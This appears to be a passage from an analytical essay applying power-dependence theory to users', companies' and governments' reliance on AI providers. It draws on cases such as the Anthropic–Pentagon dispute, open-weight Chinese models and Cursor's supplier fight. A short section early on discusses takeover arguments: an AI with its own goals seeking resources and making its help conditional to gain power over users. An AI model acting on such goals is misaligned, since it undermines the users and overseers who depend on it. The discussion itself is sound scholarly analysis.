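The experiments with empowerment rewards support the opening claim, at least while the assistant is running. But dependence grows only if the assistant's help improves by more than the user's best alternative does. The developers who lost Claude Fable 5 switched to an older model almost at once and got about as much done. Some users clearly come to depend on an assistant, but even then it isn't obvious who gets the power, whether that party can use it, or whether the user ends up with less control than before.

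### The model, the provider and the companies behind it

A model can already withhold help by refusing some requests. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, describes an example from 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government to give the agency a suitable model. The company had the discretion because it could change what the software refused.

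This would be different if a model pursued goals that its provider had not chosen. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out the usual argument for expecting this. Some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, and many of these systems would try to get money and similar resources because they help with almost any goal. Bales himself guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

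To gain power over the users who depend on it, even a model with its own goals would need some way to make its help conditional. Its provider can normally retrain or replace it, so the model would have little power over a provider with another model ready, but more if the provider's own work relied on that particular model. Whether a model gains power over users therefore depends partly on how much its provider depends on it.

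The provider also depends on other companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations, including chip makers, cloud companies and investors. They treat dependence on scarce inputs as a source of power and note that a supplier near the top of the chain affects everyone below it, including end users.

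Suppose a user's assistant is worth 10, a rival assistant is worth 9, and the user's own unaided work is worth 2. The user's dependence on the assistant's provider is only 1, the value lost by switching to the rival. But suppose both assistants run on the same cloud company's computers. If that company shut out both providers, the user would lose 8. Having two assistants to choose from protects the user against either provider but not against the cloud company, unless the providers could move elsewhere.

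A government can have the same kind of power without owning anything in the chain, as the US ban on Fable 5 showed.

### What a provider needs in order to use its position

A provider can use a user's dependence to its advantage only if it can withhold the service, which is Pfeffer and Salancik's test of discretion. It must also want something the user would resist giving. Finally, it must have less to lose than the user if they part, since otherwise the user could make demands of the provider.

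Most providers will want something their users would resist, even if only a higher price. Comparing what each side would lose is more complicated. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs the provider $5 to serve. If the provider cuts this person off, it loses $15 a month. The subscriber might lose much more, say $200 a month in work that no other tool could do, even after saving the fee.

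Now suppose the provider wants to use private conversations for advertising, which would earn it $2 a month per user. If it had only one user, its threat to cut that person off for objecting wouldn't be very believable, because it would lose $15 to protect $2. With ten million users, the provider has a reason to carry out the threat, because if it exempted everyone who objected, many more would object.

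But the provider also has to consider how many users would leave. If a share f of them leave and the others accept, its profit per original user changes from $15 to $17 × (1 − f). The demand increases profit only if f is below 2/17, about 12%. Users who could easily go elsewhere therefore protect those who couldn't, as long as the provider has to treat everyone alike. If it can identify the most dependent users and make the demand only of them, they lose this protection.

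This fits the pattern that Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, drawing on resource dependence theory. Large business customers can have notable influence on AI companies, while individual consumers usually influence them only collectively. A business can also be locked in, because an application built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another.

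A provider can benefit from lock-in without demanding anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a business customer that decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring produces evidence, which helps the customer recover some of its losses and helps a regulator penalize the vendor. Switching costs, s, reduce the share the customer can recover from δ to

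δ / (1 + s)

because a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less use for the evidence. It therefore monitors less, the regulator gets less evidence, and the vendor spends less on prevention. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 27% when s is 1 and 37% when s is 9. Their formulas give about 21% when switching is free.

These percentages come from invented parameters, so only their direction is informative. The model also assumes that the customer's recourse depends on its ability to leave. If a court would award the same compensation to a customer that couldn't leave, lock-in would do much less damage. Still, dependence could plausibly harm users this way even when the provider never threatens them, much like the accidental use of power in Molm's experiments.

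### A provider that could not hold its customer

In the best-documented dispute over an assistant's terms, the customer had more power than the provider. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic received a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

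On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that his department had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

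Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, by two votes to one, on September 25. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

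Anthropic had much less discretion than a company that runs its model on its own computers. It could limit the department's use of Claude only by contract, couldn't see how the department was using it, and had no access to the model once the government had installed it in a national security system. The appeals court still took seriously Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". That concern is consistent with Anthropic's lack of access, because a model may refuse a task because of its training even if the company can no longer reach it.

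The department did depend on Claude in the short run. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to finish moving classified work off Claude, roughly seven months after the president's order. A customer may therefore depend heavily on a provider for the next week but hardly at all for the next year, so a provider that can stop work overnight has more power than one that must give six months' notice.

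Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business, so its losses were probably larger than the value of its agreement with the department. Much of the threat came from the ban on contractors, a use of government authority that ordinary customers don't have. The case is good evidence that being useful doesn't guarantee a provider power over its customer, but it can't show how a small business would fare in the same dispute.

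The government did not get what it asked for either. Anthropic kept both restrictions and accepted the consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree "in good conscience". In Emerson's theory, each party has a limit to what it will give up to preserve a relation, and here the government's demand exceeded Anthropic's limit.

### Copies the supplier cannot take back

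Whether a supplier can withdraw an assistant depends largely on who has the model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access, as the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) explains. Users reach these models over the internet. Several Chinese developers publish their weights instead, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, modify and run the models without the developer's help.

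Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) describes one company's way out of dependence. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into an in-house model for document review that had previously run on Claude. Neither Anthropic nor Alibaba can stop that work by turning off a server.

| What the supplier might do | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
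|---|---|---|
| Shut down the version in use | Yes | No |
| Change how that version behaves | Yes | No |
| Withhold the next version | Yes | Yes |
| Go to court over its license terms | Yes | Yes |
| Keep records of conversations | Yes, unless its terms forbid it | Not if the user runs the copy privately |

A downloaded copy limits the supplier's power even over a user who wants the next version. Suppose the copy is worth 9 to the user, the next version will be worth 12, and the best option from another supplier is worth 4. If the user had only hosted access, the supplier could demand up to 8 for the next version. A user with a copy can keep using it, so the supplier can demand only up to 3. This protection weakens as the copy ages. If new software and new security threats reduce the copy's value to 6, the supplier can demand up to 6.

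The Republican chairs of two US House committees still regard dependence on downloadable Chinese models as a danger. Their November 2026 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) follows a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

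Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reported that the chairs warned that removing the models would take several years. The foreword to the chairs' report is less definite. It mentions years when describing the general pattern that Huawei and ZTE followed, which the chairs believe is also emerging in AI. But when they discuss the models themselves, they write that tracing modified copies is far harder than finding equipment and that replacing them "can take months of work".

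A company that would need months of work to replace the model is dependent on it by Emerson's definition, but that doesn't mean the Chinese developer can use this dependence. The company would have to do the work if Washington ordered it to remove the model, but the developer can't force it to do so by withdrawing a copy that is already running on the company's computers. This is probably the clearest case of dependence that gives a supplier very little power.

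The chairs do identify ways for suppliers to regain some discretion. Some newer licenses require big business customers to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and the chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered withholding its best models from foreign users. Both measures would mainly give suppliers leverage over companies that want new versions or have to worry about a lawsuit.

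CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing acts. The argument from dependence is weak for copies already in use. CNAS's warning that models may carry ideology or security vulnerabilities is stronger. A developer that had hidden a flaw in a model could exploit it without threatening to withhold anything, like the person in Baldwin's example who secretly turns up the heating. Dependence would then matter less as a source of power than as a reason for companies to keep a model they had begun to distrust.

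A user who runs a downloaded model on rented computers depends on the company that owns them. Thomson Reuters can ignore a price increase by Anthropic for the tasks it has moved, but if it runs its model on a cloud company's servers, it can't ignore a price increase by that company. It may still be in a better position than before, if it has more cloud companies to choose from than suppliers of a model as good as Claude.

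### Less control than before

Even if a provider has usable power over a user, the argument still has to show that this reduces the user's control. That step is harder than it looks, because "power" can mean two things. Bales distinguishes power over people, the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, from power to do things, the ability to carry out a broad range of actions. In an example he takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them.

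A provider's power over a user can therefore grow along with the user's power to do things. As with the manager and the secretary, a provider that has only done better work can't take back more than it gave. The shop owner from the earlier example had 3 bits of power before using the assistant and 5 bits with it. If the owner still has 3 bits without the assistant, the provider can demand at most 2, but if the owner's unassisted power has fallen to 1 bit, the provider can demand up to 4.

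In general, if y is the user's assisted power, x their unassisted power now and x₀ their unassisted power at the beginning, the provider can impose demands of up to y − x bits. Demands of c bits leave the user below the starting point if

c > y − x₀

The provider can go that far only if x is less than x₀, so a complete reversal by this route requires the user's alternatives to get worse.

Skills are only part of x. Even an owner who has kept every skill can lose an alternative through other people's choices. Their bookkeeper, for example, may retire without finding a successor because all the other shops now use assistants. Memory can have a similar effect. Dorri and Zwick argue that the user gradually becomes unable to manage the relationship without the assistant's memory of their shared history, while the assistant can work without the user's. Someone who used to keep good notes but stopped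 may be worse off after leaving the assistant than if they had never used one.

For other people, dependence is almost entirely a gain. A blind person whose assistant reads letters aloud and describes the street ahead may have had no good way to do these things alone, so the large gap between their power with and without the assistant reflects how much it has added. Avoiding dependence would mean going without the help. They can be much freer overall than someone who depends on nobody and can do very little.

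The reliability of the service then matters more than the size of the gap. With a 1% chance of being without the assistant, even the shop owner whose skills had lapsed averaged 4.96 bits, far more than the 3 bits available at the start without an assistant. The average is less reassuring if the owner would lose the assistant permanently.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, discusses this as material dependence, which exists when leaving an assistant would cause practical difficulties, not only emotional ones. In one example, a visually impaired person decides not to join a program that helps people navigate cities because an assistant already does this. The person has passed up an alternative, expecting the assistant to remain available. Gabriel and colleagues are concerned that the developer may have no matching duty to keep it running. This is a reason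 to object to the terms on which people depend on assistants, but a great deal of dependence could still be acceptable on better terms.

### Power that nobody uses

Unlike the account so far, the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom implies that the owner loses something even before the provider makes a demand. In his theory, people are unfree if somebody else has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. The traditional example is a slave whose kind master may leave him alone for a lifetime, but only because the master chooses to. Bales, drawing on Pettit, calls illegitimate power over others domination. One factor that plausibly makes power illegitimate is that its holder could use it against people's interests or without being responsive to them.

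By this standard, even a provider with a good record would already have reduced the shop owner's freedom if it could take 4 of the owner's 5 bits whenever it chose, although the owner still has all 5.

In Pettit's theory, depending on someone makes you less free only if they can interfere with you arbitrarily, meaning that nothing limits their discretion. Nearly everybody depends on an electricity company, for example, but few people feel dominated by it. If the company has to follow published rules and its customers can enforce them, it can't interfere as it pleases, so their dependence on it doesn't count as a loss of freedom.

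Two providers may be equally unlikely to exploit their users, one because its managers are decent and the other because the law forbids it. Someone who cares only about the risk of harm should be indifferent between them. On Pettit's view, only the first provider's users are dominated. The practical case for his view is that decent managers can retire or sell the company, and a risk estimate based on their past behavior won't anticipate this. Laws also change, though, so the difference may be one of degree.

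Unused power can affect how people behave. Bales mostly discusses power that AI systems would actually exercise, and he allows that some people will deny that unused power disempowers anyone. But Dorri and Zwick suggest, as a proposition to test, that users who know an assistant remembers everything may censor themselves even if nobody ever misuses the records. A company might likewise avoid criticizing a provider it can't replace. If so, the user has lost some control in the ordinary sense, and a measure of what people *could* do with the assistant would not detect it. Dorri and Zwick also expect a moderate amount of AI memory to make people better off.

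### When institutions need people less

People can also lose power because others stop depending on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI systems can provide these instead, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

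This follows from Emerson's other equation, in which people's power over an institution equals the institution's dependence on them. Suppose a strike would cost a warehouse company 8 a week and its workers 5, so the workers have an advantage of 3. If the company installs AI systems that can do most of the work, a strike might cost it only 1. It would still cost the workers 5, so the company would then have an advantage of 4. As with the child who found a second playmate, the whole change comes from one side's new alternative, and it happens even if the workers never use an assistant.

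An AI assistant that increases its user's control could contribute to this. Suppose only one secretary understands a company's ordering system, and the manager's AI assistant learns it. The manager has more control and no longer needs the secretary. If the secretary also gets an AI assistant, it may let the secretary do many new things at work, but it won't restore the influence that came from being hard to replace. A broad measure such as Heitzig and Potham's could register the loss, since a raise is now a harder goal for the secretary to reach, but only if the assistant's model of the world included how the manager would respond.

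Bales uses the term disenfranchisement for humans losing their influence over the decisions that shape civilization. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. But he is discussing AI systems that actively take power and sets aside slower routes, such as the world becoming too complex for people to understand and influence. His conclusion therefore only weakly counters Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

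A better objection is that institutions don't respond only to people whose work they need. Retired people do little paid work but have considerable political influence, because they vote and own property. Laws could protect everyone else in the same way. But retired people vote in countries where officials still need soldiers, police officers and tax collectors to carry out their orders. We can't tell from their example how well votes and property rights would protect people if AI systems did those jobs too.

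## How a dependent party can regain power

In Emerson's theory, if A has a power advantage over B, B can reduce it by needing A less or by getting A to need B more. Either party's dependence can change with how much it values what the other provides or with the alternatives it has, so Emerson concluded that exactly four changes, which he called balancing operations, can reduce a power advantage.

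He illustrated them with the three children. As before, suppose B's dependence on A is 6 and C's arrival has reduced A's dependence on B to 2. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each operation restores the balance completely.

| What happens | What changes | B's dependence on A | A's dependence on B | A's power advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C arrives | A's alternatives improve | 6 | 2 | 4 |
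| Withdrawal: B loses interest in playing with others | Value to B falls | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New alternatives: B makes another friend | B's alternatives improve | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Giving status: B makes A feel admired | Value to A rises | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Coalition: B and C agree that neither will play with A alone | A's alternatives get worse | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Withdrawal and new alternatives reduce A's power over B. Giving status and forming a coalition leave that power at 6 but give B equal power over A. B can insist on taking turns again, but would be just as lonely if A moved away. The same is true of people who gain influence over an AI provider without becoming less dependent on its assistant. They may get better terms, but if the assistant turned out to be unsafe, they would lose just as much by switching it off.

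### Wanting less and finding alternatives

Suppose the shop owner's assistant is worth 10, including 4 from selling in extra languages, and the best alternative is worth 2. If the owner decides that one language is enough, the assistant is worth only 6, and dependence falls from 8 to 4. The dependence gap in bits would not reflect this change in what the owner wants.

Other people's expectations often block withdrawal. An employee whose manager sets deadlines by what colleagues achieve with AI can't simply decide to work more slowly. Withdrawal can also be a sad way to gain independence. Emerson expected B to lose interest in play mainly if circumstances blocked the other operations, and he linked the process to the lowered ambitions of people in low castes. Few people would recommend that a blind person depend less on an assistant by ceasing to care what their letters say.

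Finding alternatives is usually more attractive. A user can subscribe to a second assistant, store a downloaded model, or keep practicing the work by hand. Emerson mentions Hopi families, in which children depended on many "mothers" instead of one.

If a backup raises the user's best alternative from 2 to 7, dependence falls from 8 to 3. The backup can also improve the current deal. Under the bargaining rules described earlier, the price would fall by 2 or 2.5, so a business that negotiates its own contract could spend 1 on a backup it never uses and still save money. A private subscriber who pays the same price as everybody else gets no discount for having a backup, so for that person it works more like insurance.

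The backup has to be usable, which takes time and money. Someone who divides their work between two assistants keeps both options open, but each assistant has only part of the history that makes its help useful.

### Becoming a customer worth keeping

A dependent party can give the stronger party status, which makes the stronger party value the relation more. Emerson counted everything from prestige to extra pay as status, and thought prestige especially useful because many people value it highly and it is easy to give. Praising the assistant achieves nothing, since the provider decides the terms. But a well-known hospital could let the provider advertise it as a customer, or a software company could send the provider unusually good reports of the model's mistakes. The provider would then lose more if that customer left.

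A subscriber can also gain power by paying more. The provider in the earlier example would lose $15 a month if a $20 subscriber left, but it would lose $150 if the same person had a $200 plan that cost $50 to serve. This extra influence is expensive, though, and a higher payment is one of the things the provider might have used its advantage to demand. An ordinary user among ten million probably has little else to offer.

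### Acting together

Losing one customer does a provider little harm because it has all the others. Discussing trade associations in *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, Jaquette notes that a supplier may not depend on any single organization but may depend heavily on all of them together. In the earlier example, the provider's demand to use private conversations for advertising stopped being profitable once about 12% of users left, so a group of that size could block it if its members really would leave.

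Customers form a coalition only if they deal with their supplier as a single party. If B and C start playing together, each gains an alternative to A, but they don't form a coalition unless they also deal with A jointly. Similarly, software companies that tell each other about rival models are finding alternatives, and they form a coalition when they negotiate one contract for all of them.

Emerson expected coalitions to work where the members can enjoy the reward jointly. Software usually meets this condition, because one customer's use leaves plenty for the others. Getting people to take part is harder, because if the provider drops its demand, everybody benefits, including users who risked nothing. The most dependent users have the strongest reason to join but can't easily threaten to leave. The provider can also offer the group's largest members a private deal, and competition law may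 limit what rival companies can agree on.

Emerson also used coalitions to explain authority, which he regarded as power that a group both supports and limits. A dean can make a professor turn in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. A law requiring AI providers to serve everyone on published terms, like the water company in the earlier example, would work similarly. The provider could still cut people off for not paying, but not for refusing to share their private messages.

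### When compliance stops hurting

Emerson distinguished the balancing operations from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting a demand hurts less. The girl in his courtship example could give up dating, which would reduce the young man's power. She could instead change her moral views so that she no longer minded his advances, which would spare her one painful choice but leave her just as vulnerable to his next demand.

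Suppose a user values an assistant at 10 and their best alternative at 2. The provider starts using private conversations for advertising, which the user dislikes enough to lower the assistant's value to 7. The provider could then impose further demands that lower it by up to 5 before the user would do better by leaving. After a year, the user no longer cares about privacy and values the assistant at 10 again. Because the user has got used to the first demand, the provider can now impose further demands that lower the value by up to 8.

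Withdrawal and cost reduction are easy to confuse because both are changes in the user's attitude. In withdrawal, the user wants the benefit less, while in cost reduction, the user minds the drawbacks of getting it less. Taking the assistant away would distinguish them, because a user who had withdrawn would hardly miss it.

A user can also come to want whatever an assistant readily supplies. For example, someone who likes writing stories with strange endings may use an assistant that nearly always produces tidy ones. The writer is disappointed at first but eventually prefers the tidy endings. This stretches Emerson's term a little, because nobody has demanded anything, but the writer has adjusted to the assistant's limits in the same way.

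The adjustment may even increase dependence. If the writer valued the assistant's stories at 6 and their own at 5, dependence was 1. After their taste changes, the writer might value the assistant's stories at 9 and their own at only 3, which makes dependence 6. Emerson thought that cost reduction generally deepens and stabilizes relations, and a change in taste is one way it could do so.

Training on approval could reward this change, since a writer who has come to like tidy endings will rate them higher. Heitzig and Potham's measure is better here because it ignores which goals a person has, so narrowing those goals doesn't by itself improve the score. But people's tastes also change for good reasons, and it would be hard to tell from ratings alone whether the writer had learned something or given up.

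Cost reduction can mean lowering one's hopes, but it can also mean reducing the actual cost of meeting a demand, as when factories become more efficient under pressure, an example Emerson mentions. Complying only for show differs from both. Jaquette gives the example of a child who is told to tidy up and throws all the toys into a closet. The child avoids some of the work but still depends on the parents.

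### What organizations do about it

According to resource dependence theory, organizations should start with whatever reduces their dependence while restricting their freedom the least. The table applies this to a company that relies on an AI provider.

| Tactic | What the company could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Send some of its work to a rival model | It has to test and maintain two systems |
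| Building in-house | Develop its own software or run its own model | It needs skilled staff and may acquire new suppliers |
| Joint bargaining | Negotiate through a trade association | It gives up some freedom to make its own deal |
| Co-optation | Invite one of the provider's executives onto its board | The provider gains influence over the company |
| Merger | Buy the provider or sell itself to one | It is expensive and hard to undo |

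In co-optation, the weaker party tries to win the stronger one's support by involving it in decisions. *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* describes this as trading sovereignty for support. The trade may be a poor one when the two sides must bargain over price. In the 1990s, fewer than 5% of large corporations had an executive of a major customer or supplier on their board, because such a director would put the corporation at a severe disadvantage in negotiations.

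The same textbook chapter treats merger as a last resort and notes that most acquisitions fail to improve performance or make it worse. The earlier evidence on power imbalance also suggests that a strong provider may not want to merge. Even after a successful merger, the company still needs the work the supplier did, and the people who now do it inside the company can gain power of their own, as the French maintenance workers did.

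### How Cursor lost a supplier and got it back

Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, shows how one of these tactics can interfere with another. Programmers liked Cursor partly because it let them choose among models from several companies. This made each model easier for them to replace, but Cursor itself relied on suppliers that also sold their own coding tools.

In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, a model they had built together. On August 14, SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's maker, at a valuation of $60 billion. Cursor now belonged to a company that made models, so it seemed much less likely to lose access to them.

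Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it planned to stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service because companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them before. The merger secured one supplier for Cursor, but it also gave OpenAI a reason and a legal right to leave.

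Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, judged that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed, since Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. That is right if Cursor needed only a good model, but it also sold a choice of models, and adding another of its own could not make up for losing outside suppliers. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, warned that developers might see the new name, which SpaceX introduced on November 30, as a sign of lock-in.

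OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the November deadline and, on December 2, announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool and includes Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement also strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI got something it wanted after threatening to leave, which looks like power in Emerson's sense. But OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and kept access to a tool that many developers use every day, so SpaceX may have had something to bargain with too.

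The programmers had little part in any of this, but they were fairly well protected because they could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, or chosen other models in the same tool. The law would have helped them less. Constantin points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider withdraws its service. Such rules improve people's alternatives without limiting a provider's discretion to withdraw.

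### Building it yourself with somebody else's AI

AI may make it easier for ordinary companies to build their own software, because a small team can now write what once took a large one. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) argues that a company that does this no longer depends on a software vendor but comes to depend on its AI supplier. He expects the new dependence to be generally less binding, because several suppliers offer similar models and the company can keep its code if it switches.

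Suppose a hotel group rents its booking system and then builds a replacement with an AI coding tool. If the original vendor had cut it off, the group couldn't have taken any bookings that night. If the AI supplier cuts it off, the new system keeps running, and the group has weeks or months to find another supplier for making changes, unless the system also needs the AI model for its daily work.

The protection depends on someone at the hotel group understanding the code. Otherwise, the group can switch between AI models but can't manage without one. Having a model write the booking system also exposes the source code and the business rules behind it to the supplier. Klotz notes that companies can avoid this exposure by running open models on their own computers, though those models lag behind the best commercial ones.

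Buying everything is also risky, because a company that never builds anything may lack the skills to judge a vendor's product or replace it later. Its alternatives can therefore get worse even while the vendor treats it well. Klotz's analysis is conceptual, and how these risks compare will vary by company. He still expects most companies to buy for payroll or medical records, where mistakes are serious and legal requirements are strict.

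In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) raises the same problem for countries. As AI produces more software, control over the models, computers and knowledge behind it becomes strategically important. A country could have thousands of companies writing their own software and still depend on a few foreign AI suppliers for the ability to change it.

### Whether the stronger side will help

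The provider could also reduce its users' dependence. An assistant can explain how it did something, let the user try first, or leave the important choices to the user, as the programming assistant of Ellis and colleagues does. The provider would have to put other options in place, such as caps on reliance, regular resets, and training that accounts for the assistant's possible failure.

Developers have adopted some rules of this kind. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and gives the example of someone who asks for code but doesn't want to learn to write it. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The new section discourages responses that could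 contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant.

These are sensible rules about how an assistant should treat people, but they do little to change the balance of power. After thinking it over, the shop owner might be delighted never to order stock again. That reliance would pass Anthropic's test, and the dependence gap would still be 4 bits. The rule seems reasonable, since an assistant that forced lessons on the owner would be annoying. But a rule about conversations can't determine how much notice the provider gives before closing the service, or whether users can take their history to a rival.

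A company that gains from dependence may still have reasons to reduce it. New customers who fear being trapped may prefer a provider that makes leaving easy. A large power advantage can also make cooperation worse, as it seems to have done for the carmakers. And some people at the company may think reducing dependence is the right thing to do.

The first reason weakens once customers have signed up. A provider might make switching easy while it competes for them and harder after they rely on it. Customers therefore have more reason to trust a commitment the provider can't easily take back, such as a long contract or a model they can download. The kind of reliance also matters, because a provider probably gives up less revenue by discouraging a lonely user from talking to a chatbot all night than by helping a large business do without it.

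### Do power networks close?

Emerson predicted more broadly that "power networks tend to achieve closure." A network closes when people who were connected only through a stronger party connect directly. If B and C become friends, each of the three children has two possible playmates, and nobody has an advantage.

B and C might instead make friends with two newcomers, D and E, so that the children form the line D–B–A–C–E. This makes B and C less dependent on A, but D now depends on B, and E on C, because they have nobody else to play with. If each child can play with only one other per afternoon, the children are in the same positions as the five people in the exchange experiments. B and C then have the strongest positions, and A, who used to dominate, has a weak position in the middle.

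AI customers have gained or kept alternatives, as Emerson would expect when they want to depend less on one supplier. The developers who lost Claude Fable 5 had another model to turn to, Thomson Reuters has its own adapted model, and the tool formerly called Cursor still offers models from several competing companies.

But little of this is closure in his sense, because customers mostly can't supply each other. Two shops that rely on the same assistant can't provide each other with a replacement the way two children on the same street can become playmates. Downloadable models come closest, since a company with a copy can pass it on if the license allows, but somebody else still has to train the next version.

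Emerson's example of the loan agent fits the AI market better. He claimed only that builders who depend on a single lender are "ready" to receive new ones, not that any will arrive. Businesses have shown the same readiness by adopting cheap Chinese models. But training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that few companies can meet the demand, and many of those rely on the same chipmakers and data center owners.
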